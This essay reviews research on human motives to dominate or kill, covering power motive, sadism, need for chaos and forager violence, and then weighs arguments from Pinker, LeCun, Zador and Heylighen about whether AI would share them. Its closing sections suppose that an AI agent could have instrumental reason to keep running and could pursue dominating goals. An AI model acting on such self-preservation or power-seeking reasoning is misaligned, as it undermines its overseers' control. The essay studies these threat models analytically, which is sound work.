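The wish to dominate needs its own explanation, since a person can want power without wanting to hurt anybody. The psychologists David McClelland and David Winter treated it as an often unconscious motive that varies in strength between people, so they measured it indirectly. They asked people to write a story about each of several pictures, then counted the passages in which a character tried to control, influence or impress someone. Winter developed the scoring, set out in *The Power Motive* (1973), by comparing stories by students who had just watched a film of John F. Kennedy's inauguration with stories by students who had watched a neutral film.

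Winter later scored the inaugural addresses of American presidents in the same way. Presidents with more power imagery in their speeches were more likely to take the country into a war. But there have been few presidents, most had speechwriters, and a president who expects a war may talk about power for that reason. The picture-story method also has a limitation, because if a film can change a person's score, the score partly reflects what that person has recently seen as well as what he lastingly wants.

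McClelland and Winter took the core of the motive to be having an effect on other people. Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016) questioned this in *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*. A powerful position offers both influence over others and autonomy, which is freedom from their influence. A manager can give orders to her staff and ignore most of the orders that other people would like to give her. To find out whether people want power for influence or for autonomy, Lammers and colleagues ran nine studies across Europe, the United States and India. In some, they measured how far people experienced their power as influence or as autonomy, and how much power they wanted. In others, they changed these experiences and tested whether the desire for power changed too.

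Experiencing power as autonomy predicted a desire for more power, and gaining autonomy satisfied that desire. Experiencing power as influence did not predict the desire, and gaining influence did not satisfy it. This evidence is stronger than a correlation alone because experiments also tested whether changing people's autonomy changes what they want.

The finding should be generalized with care. People may say they want to be free rather than to rule because it sounds better, a bias the picture stories were designed to avoid. An average across ordinary people is also weak evidence about the rare person who would like to be a dictator. People who gain one of the two kinds of power usually gain the other too, which led Leach, Weick and Lammers (2017), in *Does influence beget autonomy?*, to build and test a model of how the two are related.

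*Power and Choice* similarly proposes that power and choice both serve a need for personal control, so people who lack one will want more of the other. *Allure of Power* (2025) cites economic experiments in which people valued the right to make a decision even when it did not raise their earnings. It says economists have largely neglected the appeal of controlling what happens to other people, and suggests that one source of that appeal is caring what others get. A philanthropist and a man with a grudge would then want power for the same reason, though one would use it to help people and the other to harm them.

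If Lammers and colleagues are right, many people who seek power would settle for being left alone. That makes the wish for power less alarming in people who can get freedom another way, such as by changing jobs. It is more worrying when others could always take that freedom away, because controlling those people may then be the only way to keep it.

### Pleasure in cruelty

Baumeister thought that sadists, who hurt others because they enjoy it, were a small minority of violent people. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) tested whether a taste for cruelty could predict what ordinary students do. They asked 71 psychology students to choose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing live bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring the pain of ice water. The killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching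 noise, and the bugs were named Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. A barrier the students didn't know about kept the bugs away from the blades.

Just over a quarter of the students chose to kill bugs, and the same number chose to help kill them. The odds of choosing to kill rose by a factor of 2.1 with each standard deviation increase in a student's score on a questionnaire about sadism, the enjoyment of other people's pain. This held after controlling for sex, fear of bugs and the Dark Triad traits (psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, which is a cold readiness to manipulate people). Sadism was unrelated to sensitivity to disgust, so being less easily disgusted did not explain the result. Among the high scorers, those who killed reported more pleasure afterwards than those who had picked another job.

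The result is fragile. The confidence interval ran from almost no effect to a very large one, and the link was not statistically significant without the adjustments for sex and fear of bugs (p = 0.10). The students had also chosen their own jobs, so some of the killers' extra pleasure may have come from getting the job they wanted.

In their second experiment, Buckels and colleagues had another 71 students play a reaction game for the chance to blast a human opponent with noise. The opponent was fictitious and always set the blast at zero, so the students had nothing to avenge. Thirty-two of the students could blast the opponent without doing any extra work. Among them, sadism correlated at 0.57 with the strength of the blasts, and psychopathy at 0.62. The other 39 had to count letters in nonsense text before each blast. Among them, sadism correlated at 0.40 with how often a student did this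 tedious work to hurt the opponent, while psychopathy correlated at 0.22 and narcissism and Machiavellianism hardly at all.

This part of the paper bears most directly on harm as a final goal, because the students had to endure boredom and got only the blast in return, but it also has the weakest evidence. Once the analysis included the Dark Triad, the effect of sadism was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and the published statistics imply that this test used only about 27 students. Buckels and colleagues concluded that only sadists will work to hurt an innocent person, but with so few people the gap between 0.40 and 0.22 could easily be chance.

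Later work has strengthened the general finding. Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019), in *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*, ran eight studies with 2,255 people and found that sadism predicted aggression against innocent targets as well as provokers, even after controlling for other dark traits. Sadistic people enjoyed the attack more when they believed the victim was suffering, but they felt worse afterwards, which doesn't fit well with the idea that cruelty reliably brings pleasure. Circumstances also matter. Pfattheicher and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*, let people put maggots through a coffee grinder and found that those they had first bored with a dull film were more likely to do so.

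### The need for chaos

Petersen and colleagues studied who wants to see the whole social order destroyed, a wish they call the "need for chaos". They measured it by asking people how far they agreed with seven statements, such as "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". They ran eight surveys of 10,921 people in total in the United States between 2018 and 2022. In the first survey, the average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1; most people firmly rejected the statements, but a minority agreed with many of them.

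Petersen and colleagues suggest that the need for chaos is a way to seek dominance from a weak position, rather than simply hatred of the world. People who care about rank have reason to defend the existing order if they are near the top, but those near the bottom may hope to rise if it collapses, particularly if they are good at conflict. The researchers tested this by measuring how willing people were to take risks for status. Greater willingness went with a stronger need for chaos among people who felt lonely or near the bottom of society, but the link disappeared among those who felt near the top or not lonely at all.

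A survey of 1,006 white and 1,157 Black Americans then measured several kinds of grievance separately. Need for chaos was most strongly linked to the feeling of personally losing a deserved place in society. Each standard-deviation increase in that feeling was associated with a score about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points for the feeling of being personally held back. When all the grievances were analyzed together, the belief that one's group was being held back had no association with need for chaos, and the belief that one's group was losing its place was associated with a slightly lower score. Black men had the highest average scores, but need for chaos rose more steeply with most kinds of grievance among white men than in any other group.

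The scores also predicted willingness to share hostile political rumours. People who scored one standard deviation higher were on average about 10 points (out of 100) more willing, with estimates between 4 and 19 points in different surveys. High scorers were willing to spread rumours even about the party they supported. They were somewhat less likely than others to say that they chose a rumour because it was true. Instead they said that it would amuse their friends or mobilise people against groups they disliked. These survey answers show intentions to share rumours, not actual sabotage. PsyPost's *The need for chaos is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories* (2023) describes another study that found a similar link, but that study was also observational, so it could not show that the need for chaos causes the sharing.

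It is also unclear whether chaos is these people's ultimate goal. Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues (2021), in *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, used surveys in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States to look for different types among the high scorers. Some seemed to want to rebuild society, while others seemed to enjoy destruction for its own sake. About a fifth of people scored high, but according to PsyPost's *Need for chaos study shows some people only support disruptive activism* (2022), the researchers thought a considerable fraction of these imagined rebuilding institutions without violence. Petersen and colleagues, by contrast, denied that the people in their own surveys were idealists seeking a better society for everyone. Both views could be partly right, because a person may sincerely want a new society in which he has a better place.

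A German-language test of the scale separates the two wishes more clearly. Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, surveyed 817 people. A model with separate factors for enjoying destruction and wanting to rebuild best fitted the answers to the original seven statements, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The two factors correlated at 0.64, so people who enjoyed the thought of destruction also tended to want a fresh start. About three quarters of participants averaged below 2 out of 7 on the enjoyment statements.

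Need for chaos correlated with justifying political violence (0.48) and with a general measure of dark personality (0.46). Its correlation with a low opinion of one's own status was only 0.10, which did not meet the significance threshold Bertrams and Krispenz had set in advance. This gives only weak support to the idea that social failure alone makes people destructive. It does not refute Petersen and colleagues, because they expect the effect in people who have both low status and a strong desire for it, and these simple correlations do not test that combination.

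The scale is a poor measure of intent. One of its statements is about getting a kick out of natural disasters in foreign countries, which a person can do without planning to harm anyone.

### What each motive requires

These causes depend on human psychology to different degrees. Some affect only a creature that has feelings or cares about its status, while others would affect anything that pursues a goal and has beliefs about how to reach it.

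| Cause | What it requires | Does it depend on feelings or rank? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain | A goal, and a belief that force will help to reach it | No |
| Ideals | A goal for how others should live or be treated, and a belief that force will bring it about | No, though outrage often adds to it |
| Power as a means to autonomy | A goal that other people could obstruct | No |
| Revenge as deterrence | Something to protect, and rivals who learn from what happens to others | No |
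| Wounded pride | A view of one's own worth that an insult can injure | Yes, both |
| Frustration, in Berkowitz's version | A blocked goal that causes displeasure | Yes, feelings |
| Chaos as a way to rise | A low place in a social order and a wish for a higher one | Yes, rank |
| Sadism | Pleasure in another's suffering | Yes, feelings |

Social learning is not in the table because it is a way of acquiring behaviour and can accompany any of these motives. It requires only a learner that can copy what it observes and form expectations about the consequences.

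The causes that don't require feelings don't require a body either. Many human goals, such as food and safety, come from having a body, but reasoning from a goal to a plan of attack does not depend on hunger or pain. Frustration belongs partly with these causes, because someone who removes a person in his way as the quickest route to his goal is acting for gain and need not be angry. Harm might in principle also be a final goal without pleasure, since people can want something without enjoying it. The experiments on sadism give no evidence about that case, because they concern people who do enjoy harming others.

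In people, even planned violence usually involves some emotion. Dugré and colleagues pooled 67 brain-imaging studies that had measured how aggressive the participants were. Reactive aggression was associated with differences in the amygdala, which helps to process threats, and in the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain area involved in defence. Proactive, or planned, aggression was also associated with differences in the amygdala, as well as in the septal area. The participants were looking at faces or doing other tasks in a scanner, not attacking anyone. The results describe human brains and do not show that planning an attack requires these structures.

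A goal and a belief can be enough to produce the intent, but they rarely lead a person to act on it. Most people have had a rival whose removal would have helped them, and they did not even consider killing him. Affection, conscience, fear of punishment and the expectation of needing him later hold people back. Psychopaths lack part of this restraint, which may be why so many of their killings are instrumental. To predict whether someone will choose violence, we therefore need to know what he cares about besides his goal.

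## Whether the intent is found in all humans

If goals and restraints differ from person to person, the intent to dominate or destroy may be strong in some people and missing in others. Many writers still call it universal, which can mean that every human can form such an intent, that every society contains people who act on it, or that every person has the motive. Evidence for one of these claims is often easy to mistake for evidence for another. For comparison, almost anyone can learn to swim, but some desert peoples may never have had a swimmer, and many people who can swim don't want to.

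### Toddlers who hit

The psychologist Richard Tremblay followed children in Quebec from infancy to find out when physical aggression begins. In *The Search for the Age of "Onset" of Physical Aggression* (1999), he and his colleagues found that by 17 months about four in five children had hit, bitten, kicked or pushed someone, according to their mothers. In *Physical Aggression During Early Childhood* (2004), they tracked 572 children up to age three and a half. About 28% showed little or no physical aggression, 58% showed a modest amount and 14% showed a lot, and in the last two groups it rose with age. Most children hit less as they get older, so Tremblay concluded that children learn to stop attacking people more than they learn to start.

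Differences between children also appear early. *The Role of Inhibitory Control, Attention and Vocabulary in Physical Aggression Trajectories* (van Adrichem, Huijbregts and colleagues, 2020) used mothers' reports on 182 children at 12, 20 and 30 months. Some children were already more aggressive than others at 12 months. Some stayed at a high or low level, while others' aggression rose or fell. *Modeling trajectories of physical aggression from infancy to pre-school age* (Nærde, Janson and Stoolmiller, 2024) describes nine such paths among 1,159 Norwegian children followed from age one to five. Harsh parenting, the child's sex and the presence of siblings helped predict which path a child took.

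These findings make it unlikely that people use force only because they have watched others do it. They don't rule out imitation, since toddlers can copy their siblings as well as fight with them over toys. They are also weak evidence about intent. A one-year-old who bites to keep a toy may not know that the bite hurts, and a mother's report records the bite but not its purpose. Toddlers show an early readiness to use force, which is one ingredient of a plan to dominate or kill, but they can't yet make such a plan.

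### Thoughts of killing

Many adults have imagined killing someone. For a 1993 paper, the psychologists Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets asked 760 undergraduates to describe the last time they had thought about it, including whom they thought of killing and how. According to *Do Humans Have Evolved Homicide Mechanisms?* (2023), 79% of the men and 58% of the women reported at least one such fantasy.

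The evolutionary psychologist David Buss later asked 5,000 people, 375 of them murderers, whether they had ever fantasized about killing someone. According to Dayton Daily News' *About the Author*, 91% of men and 84% of women had. Men and women differed more in what triggered these fantasies than in whether they had them, according to UT Austin's *Human nature mating motives may lead to murder book theorizes* (2005). Of the men who had thought of murdering their partners, 54% had the thought because she ended the relationship. Crabb, in *The material culture of homicidal fantasies*, found that most of the students' fantasies followed a frustrating or threatening encounter and involved a weapon such as a gun or knife.

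The exact percentages mean little because students don't represent humanity as a whole, and asking people to describe the last time they thought of killing someone encourages them to find an example. A fantasy is also different from an intention. A clerk who pictures his manager falling under a train has not decided to push him, and might be horrified if it happened. But people can only imagine killing someone on purpose if they can think of a death as something they could cause, so the fantasies are good evidence that this ability is very common.

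Stronger evidence comes from ordinary people who have killed. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion of about 500 men, many of them middle-aged family men from Hamburg. In July 1942 the battalion shot some 1,500 Jews at the Polish village of Józefów. The commander had told the older men they could decline, and about a dozen did at once. Browning estimated that 10 to 20% of the men assigned to the shooting avoided it or stopped partway through. Although nobody had picked these men for cruelty, critics reply that years of antisemitic propaganda had prepared them, so they weren't ordinary in every sense.

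The claim that nearly all adults have the capacity for this intent is therefore well supported, but it is hard to refute. No study can show that a woman who never has a violent thought wouldn't have had one in other circumstances. Because the claim is compatible with almost any observation, it is also of little use for predicting what a particular person will do.

### Killing among mobile foragers

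Hobbes thought that people with no common power over them live in a war of every man against every man, while Rousseau blamed property and inequality for making them warlike. The modern debate is mainly about hunter-gatherers, because all humans lived by foraging until about 12,000 years ago (*Proving communal warfare among hunter-gatherers*, 2015). *Pacifying Hunter-Gatherers* (Hames, 2019) describes a split between "Rousseauians", who hold that foragers had almost no war until a late stage, and "Hobbesians", who hold that violence among them was fairly common but variable.

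Only outsiders can write records of societies that have no writing, and contact with those outsiders may change how much these societies fight. *Proving communal warfare among hunter-gatherers* calls this problem with the evidence the "contact paradox".

Scholars can choose the societies that suit their argument. To avoid this, Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, took all 21 societies in a standard worldwide sample that met published criteria for mobile foragers. They listed every killing in the earliest good descriptions of each society, 148 in all. The Tiwi of Australia accounted for 69 of these.

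| What the killing was about | Tiwi | Other 20 societies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A dispute between individuals | 24 | 50 |
| A feud between families | 0 | 6 |
| Execution of a member of the group | 0 | 3 |
| Execution of an outsider | 4 | 3 |
| A dispute between groups | 38 | 12 |
| Accident | 3 | 3 |
| Cannibalism during starvation | 0 | 2 |

Where the sources made clear who had killed whom, 55% of the events had one killer and one victim. Men often killed over a particular woman or to avenge a relative. Only two killings arose from disputes over land or resources. In 10 of the 21 societies, the sources described no killing by more than one person, and in three (the Micmac, the Semang and the Mbuti) they described no killing at all. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most of the events were homicides, a few were feuds and only a minority were war.

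The economist Samuel Bowles, whose work Fry and Söderberg had criticised, objected in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg "Lethal aggression in mobile forager bands"* (2013) that they had ignored archaeology and left out settled foragers, some of whom fought a great deal. All 21 societies also lived under at least the formal authority of a state, which had an interest in stopping them from fighting. The list of killings was also incomplete. It included two among the Andaman Islanders, both within a tribe, but omitted raids in which one Andaman tribe killed four members of others, which are described in a classic ethnography that Fry and Söderberg cited.

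Bowles also disputed their treatment of the Tiwi as an exception. In his own data, the share of all Tiwi deaths caused by fighting between groups was below average. He added that his theory about the evolution of altruism required only that some groups sometimes fought and that the groups with more cooperative members tended to win, not that war was common or the main cause of violent death.

Part of this disagreement is over the definition of "war". Fry and Söderberg classified killings partly by motive, so they did not count it as war when a man helped a friend kill his wife's lover. Bowles counts it as war when two or more people kill a member of another group, whatever their reason. Glowacki (2024), in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, uses a similar definition. He concludes that small-scale war and cooperation between groups are both older than farming.

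Archaeological evidence does not show widespread fighting between groups before farming, according to *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* (Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio, 2021). The paper adds that some peoples whom writers cite as warlike ancestors were not hunter-gatherers. But there are clear cases of massacre among early farmers. *A massacre of early Neolithic farmers in the high Pyrenees* (Alt, Tejedor Rodríguez and colleagues, 2020) describes nine adults and children killed at Els Trocs around 5300 BCE with arrows and heavy blows. The attackers may have been another group of farmers, or foragers defending their land.

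The argument over war matters less for the intent to destroy than it seems, because a man who kills his rival over a woman also intends a death. The three societies with no recorded killings matter more, but they are weak evidence that nobody there ever killed. A society of 500 people might have a rate of 30 killings per 100,000 people a year, several times the world average today. An anthropologist who stayed there for two years would expect 0.3 killings and have about a 74% chance of seeing none. She would also hear about older killings, unless people preferred not to discuss them with her.

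### How far societies go in war

Societies also differ in how much of an enemy population they set out to kill in war. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* (Basava, December 2025) compared 73 societies, from small bands to empires. It scored each society by how many of eight groups of enemies its fighters tended to kill: male and female infants, children, younger adults and older adults. In 33 societies, fighters at least sometimes killed everyone. In two, they never killed members of more than one group, presumably young men.

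Larger and more centralised societies were not clearly more or less indiscriminate. Societies that conquered territory scored about one point higher on average, but the estimate was so uncertain that there may be no difference. These results give little support to Rousseau's idea that civilisation made people brutal, or to the opposite idea that it tamed them.

Where small societies did limit killing in war, the rules were often specific. Mae Enga custom in New Guinea protected women, children, the wounded and refugees. Kapauku warriors, also in New Guinea, were allowed to kill small boys in an enemy village but not to injure women, even women who were attacking them. Small societies mostly had practical reasons for wiping out an enemy. The Jivaro did it so that no one would be left to take revenge, and fighters on Chuuk did it to take land. Basava suggests that aims such as racial purity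 or a perfect society are less likely to drive small societies.

Basava looked for societies with well-described wars, so her study cannot show that all societies make war. Her scale can't distinguish fighters who kill whomever they meet from fighters who mean to destroy a people. The study does show that the readiness to kill a whole village is not limited to states or to any one kind of society.

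The same conditions can affect violence differently in foraging and farming societies. McCool, Vernon and colleagues (2022), in *Subsistence strategy mediates ecological drivers of human violence*, compared 53 populations using injuries on skeletons and records of violent death. Foragers were most violent in rich, uniform environments, while farmers were most violent in poor, patchy ones. They suggest that foragers with food to spare fight directly for status and mates, whereas farmers fight for land and stores that can bring them both. The comparison is rough, because most of the evidence on farmers came from skeletons and the evidence on foragers from anthropologists. If the explanation is right, foragers and farmers may kill for different immediate reasons.

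Whether every society shows the behaviour depends on which behaviour is meant. Deliberate killing probably occurs in every society of any size over a long enough time. War may not occur in every society, and the deliberate extermination of an enemy certainly does not.

### Bands that keep would-be rulers down

Mobile foragers also seem to be a counterexample to a universal wish to rule, because many of their bands have no chief who can give orders. *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution* (Lee, 2019) stresses how much foragers share food and treat men and women as equals. Boehm, whose work Wrangham drew on, argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that foragers are equal because they work at it. When a man boasts, hoards meat or starts giving orders, the others gossip about him, then mock him, then ignore what he says. If he persists, they may move away from him or drive him out, and as a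 last resort they kill him. Boehm called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which the ordinary members join together to dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.

A well-known example comes from Lee's fieldwork among the !Kung of the Kalahari. He bought a huge ox for a Christmas feast, and for days people told him it was a bag of bones. They later explained that they always belittle a hunter's kill, because a young man who brings in a lot of meat may think of himself as a chief.

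Rousseauians can point out that people lived without rulers for most of their history, so domination is not inevitable. Hobbesians can answer that people would not need customs against domination if nobody wanted to dominate. Both inferences are fair given Boehm's account. He thought that humans inherited both a tendency to dominate and a strong dislike of being dominated, and that a coalition of people who dislike being dominated can hold the tendency in check.

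His evidence is compatible with only a few people wanting to rule, since a band needs its customs even if only one man in twenty would become a tyrant. The customs are better evidence that most people dislike being ruled, because they work only if most members take part. Lammers and colleagues found something similar in modern surveys, where people wanted power mostly to be free from others.

The anthropologist James Woodburn offered a simpler explanation of why these bands have no chiefs. In *Egalitarian Societies* (1982), he argued that people who eat food within a day or so of finding it, own little and can camp wherever they like give a would-be ruler nothing to control, and can leave. Fry and Söderberg found only three executions of a group member among their 148 killings. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because it could mean either that few men tried to rule or that mockery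 usually stopped them.

### How the motive varies between people

Men commit most killings. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime reported in its *Global Study on Homicide* (2019) that about 90% of homicide suspects worldwide were male, and women took part in only 4% of the killings in Fry and Söderberg's sample. This gap is far wider than the one in homicidal fantasies. Many women have thought of killing someone but very few do it, so the sexes seem to differ largely in how often they act on the thought. Differences in strength, fear of injury and potential gain might all contribute.

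Societies with more aggressive men also tend to have more aggressive women. Campbell (1999) cites a study of 101 societies in which male and female aggression correlated at 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Conditions in a society probably affect both sexes, though some of the correlation may arise because some observers record more aggression than others, by both men and women.

Within each sex, serious violence is concentrated in a few people. Falk and colleagues examined the records of 2.5 million Swedes in *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime convictions* (2014). About 4% had been convicted of a violent crime, and 1% accounted for nearly two thirds of the convictions. Convictions leave out unreported violence, and people in a peaceful country have few reasons to kill, so violence in the same population might have been less concentrated in a civil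 war.

Personality tests measure the motive more directly. In *The Dark Core of Personality* (2018), Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler proposed that psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and similar traits share a common core. They defined it as a tendency to put one's own benefit first while disregarding, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. People score at every level of such traits, with no gap separating high scorers from everyone else. High scores are uncommon, and estimates of how many people are "psychopaths" depend on the cutoff a researcher chooses. In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (2021), Sanz-García and colleagues pooled surveys of 11,497 adults and estimated the prevalence at 4.5%, but at only 1.2% when using the standard clinical checklist.

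A low but nonzero score on such a test does not show that a person has even a trace of the wish to rule or kill, because it may reflect only some selfishness. The common core includes both accepting harm to others to get a promotion and wanting the harm itself, which are different motives. Petersen and colleagues also found, using their measure of the need for chaos, that most people flatly reject statements about wanting to destroy things.

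Where people live also makes some difference. *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in "dark" personality across countries and US states* (Zettler and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires from about 1.8 million people in 183 countries and 144,000 people in the United States. It compared their scores with levels of corruption, inequality, poverty and violence about two decades earlier. People from places where these had been worse tended to score higher on dark personality. One explanation is that people who grow up where cheats do better than those who follow the rules learn to put themselves first.

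Measuring the conditions first makes it less likely that dark personalities caused them but doesn't rule it out, because corruption and poverty tend to last for generations. The participants were volunteers who took an online test, and the kind of person who does that may differ between Denmark and a country where few people have internet access. The finding is also about averages, and every country has plenty of people with low scores.

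The claim that every person has the motive to dominate or destroy has the least support. People differ widely in how much they want to dominate or harm others, and some of that difference appears to depend on their circumstances.

### Inferring from humans to other minds

All humans have the capacity to form an intent to dominate or destroy, but not all of them form it. Some people argue that any intelligent being would have this intent because all humans do, but that wouldn't follow even if the intent were universal. Humans share a recent ancestry, so a trait can be common to all of them because their ancestors had it, and eight billion people can't be counted as eight billion independent cases. For example, the fact that nearly all humans have ten fingers doesn't show that intelligence requires ten fingers.

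Many intelligent people have no wish to rule anyone, so intelligence alone does not produce that wish. Critics of the comparison between humans and machines can fairly use this point, but it doesn't prove that a different kind of mind would be harmless. Any mind that can plan could plan a killing if its goals and situation gave it a reason to.

A rare motive can still do great harm if the person who has it commands an army. In the bands Boehm described, the others could control one ambitious man because he was never stronger than all of them together and was vulnerable while he slept. Most humans behave well, but that may depend partly on nobody being able to overpower everyone else, so their behaviour may not be a good guide to how a powerful non-human mind would behave.

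## The view that machines lack it because they did not evolve

Humans may be a poor guide to other minds, and some critics of AI doom scenarios find that reassuring. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection produced the human drive to dominate.
2. Intelligence is a separate trait, an ability to reach goals that does not determine what the goals are.
3. AI systems have not gone through that kind of selection.
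4. Therefore AI systems have no drive to dominate, however intelligent they become.

### Pinker, LeCun and Zador

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) argues that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He attributes history's despots and serial killers to natural selection acting on testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. He finds it telling that many people who predict disaster never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to rule or to kill innocents.

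In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker mainly argues that intelligence is separate from goals. He thinks that people who expect clever machines to subdue humans, as humans have subdued other animals, confuse beliefs with desires. An agent can get better at working out how to change the world without wanting to change it in any particular way. Human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because human intelligence evolved through competition. He sees no law that would require every intelligent system to have those goals.

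Pinker also rejects the fear that a machine would cause a disaster by carrying out a harmless order too literally, such as turning people into paper clips because somebody asked for paper clips. He argues that this would require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. The machine would also have to be able to rewire brains but unable to understand what an order meant. However, a machine could understand what people want without wanting it too, as a con artist does with his victims, and Pinker's own distinction between being smart and wanting something allows for this.

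The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argue that even the simplest animals have instincts to survive and reproduce, and that intelligence evolved because it served those ends. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals win rank, which they say is why people find it hard to think of intelligence without dominance. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win a fight but do not make it want to fight. In their view, engineers can build intelligence without a survival instinct, so it can serve whatever goals people set for it.

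LeCun and Zador add that people might see the matter differently if they had evolved from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans are largely solitary. LeCun and Zador say that the females do not seek dominance and that the males occasionally fight over females. They infer from such cases that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They also claim that the humans who seek power are rarely the smartest.

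### What they have held since

Pinker has kept his argument about motives but become less optimistic about AI. In Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), he called artificial general intelligence an incoherent idea, like a "general machine", and was impressed that ChatGPT could write plausible prose without overt goals. When the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate in September 2026, Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) and stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are preposterous. A Chinese summary of the letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, reports that he still thinks such scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. But he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly.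 He now takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously.

That admission matters because in 2015 he had relied on slow progress, and on engineers adding safeguards as routinely as they add them to table saws. Both affect whether somebody might carelessly build a dangerous motive into a machine, though neither affects the machine's origins.

Pinker also claims that intelligence is a collection of separate skills rather than one quantity. Alexander argues against this in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, citing an analysis in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. He says the models that translate and write better are also better at acting as agents over long periods. This is evidence about ability, and a more capable agent need not have worse goals, though any bad goal it did have would be more dangerous.

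LeCun has not become more worried either. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*, published while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, reports that he thinks AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid is. His technical proposals are harder to reconcile with the 2019 essay. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he described a machine with a built-in module that would compute its discomfort, the counterpart of pain and hunger in an animal. Designers could use the module to make a robot prefer standing up, having a full energy supply, or influencing the state of the world. The following year, *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence Through NeuroAI*, by Zador, LeCun and colleagues, urged engineers to learn from animal brains and build machines that handle the physical world as well as animals do.

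This is all consistent with the claim that intelligence and drives are separable. LeCun would choose the machine's drives himself, and domination is not among them. But a machine designed to prefer a full battery and to affect its surroundings has something close to a survival instinct.

### Heylighen's argument from self-maintenance

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) gives a more detailed version. He begins with the fact that an organism must take in food and energy, rebuild its own parts and get rid of waste, and dies if this process stops for long. Biologists call the process autopoiesis, Greek for "self-production". Unlike a river, which does nothing to refill itself when it dries up, a thirsty animal will walk a long way to find water.

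Natural selection removed the organisms that were bad at maintaining themselves. The survivors have internal checks that reject a harmful action before it can kill them. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids a poison without needing to know what poison is. For Heylighen, such checks are the origin of all value, because they divide the world into things good or bad for the organism. He traces dominance to competition for resources, which led to pecking orders in group-living animals and to wars and coups in humans.

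A language model does not maintain itself in this way, because it produces answers for other people rather than its own parts. If the electricity failed, the model would stop and would not try to restore the power, because the data centre's staff do that. Its goals come from the user's request, though it may set itself smaller goals to fulfil it. Developers and customers keep the systems that are useful to them, and Heylighen expects this to favour systems that submit to users and flatter them over systems that compete with them. He therefore worries more about chatbots that encourage a user's delusions than about chatbots that want to rule. He also argues that no machine could compute a plan against every possible obstacle, and that human writing gives models moral values along with knowledge.

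Heylighen is probably right that a language model does not feel hunger or fear death as an animal does, but this may not rule out an intent to dominate. He grants that models have "acquired preferences", as opposed to the "inherent values" of organisms, but an acquired goal is enough for intent. A hired killer intends his victim's death even though the goal came from a client and he may have nothing against the victim.

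People also kill for reasons that do not help them survive. A suicide bomber destroys his own body, though Heylighen's account says his values come from the need to maintain it. Heylighen could answer that the bomber's loyalty and anger evolved in creatures that had to stay alive. That would explain how humans came to have such motives, but it would not show that every agent with a motive to kill must have a life to protect.

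His description also fits a chatbot better than an agent. He notes that a language model is active only while it processes an input. But an agent receives the result of each action as a new input, so it can work for hours without a message from anyone. An agent with a week's work to do needs a computer that runs for a week, so it has a reason to keep the computer running even if it does not care about existing.

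The critics also disagree with one another. Pinker, LeCun and Zador rely on intelligence being separable from goals, whereas Heylighen denies that knowledge and values can be separated in language models. Heylighen's claim, if true, is more reassuring, because a model would absorb decent values as it learned. If only the other three are right, greater intelligence makes a machine's goals neither worse nor better.

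### Testosterone, intelligence and rank

There is better evidence for an evolved drive to seek rank than for an evolved drive to kill. Killing in humans may be a by-product of the ability to plan.

LeCun and Zador are right about the elephants. *Fission–Fusion Processes Weaken Dominance Networks of Female Asian Elephants* (de Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer, 2017) found much weaker hierarchies among females in Sri Lanka than among female African savannah elephants, which rank themselves clearly, largely by age. Since both kinds of elephant are intelligent, intelligence alone doesn't determine how much animals care about rank. But testosterone is not an obvious explanation for a difference between two groups of females. The researchers pointed instead to plentiful food and loose, shifting groups, which leave less to fight over.

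Female orangutans are sometimes violent. *The Dark Side of the Red Ape* (Marzec et al., 2016) describes a female in Borneo who attacked an older female and, with a male's help, fatally wounded her. Spotted hyenas are harder to reconcile with the testosterone claim. Females usually outrank the males that join their clan, even though those males tend to have more testosterone in their blood. In *Social Support Drives Female Dominance in the Spotted Hyaena* (2019), Vullioud and colleagues found that the animal that could count on more allies usually won a contest.

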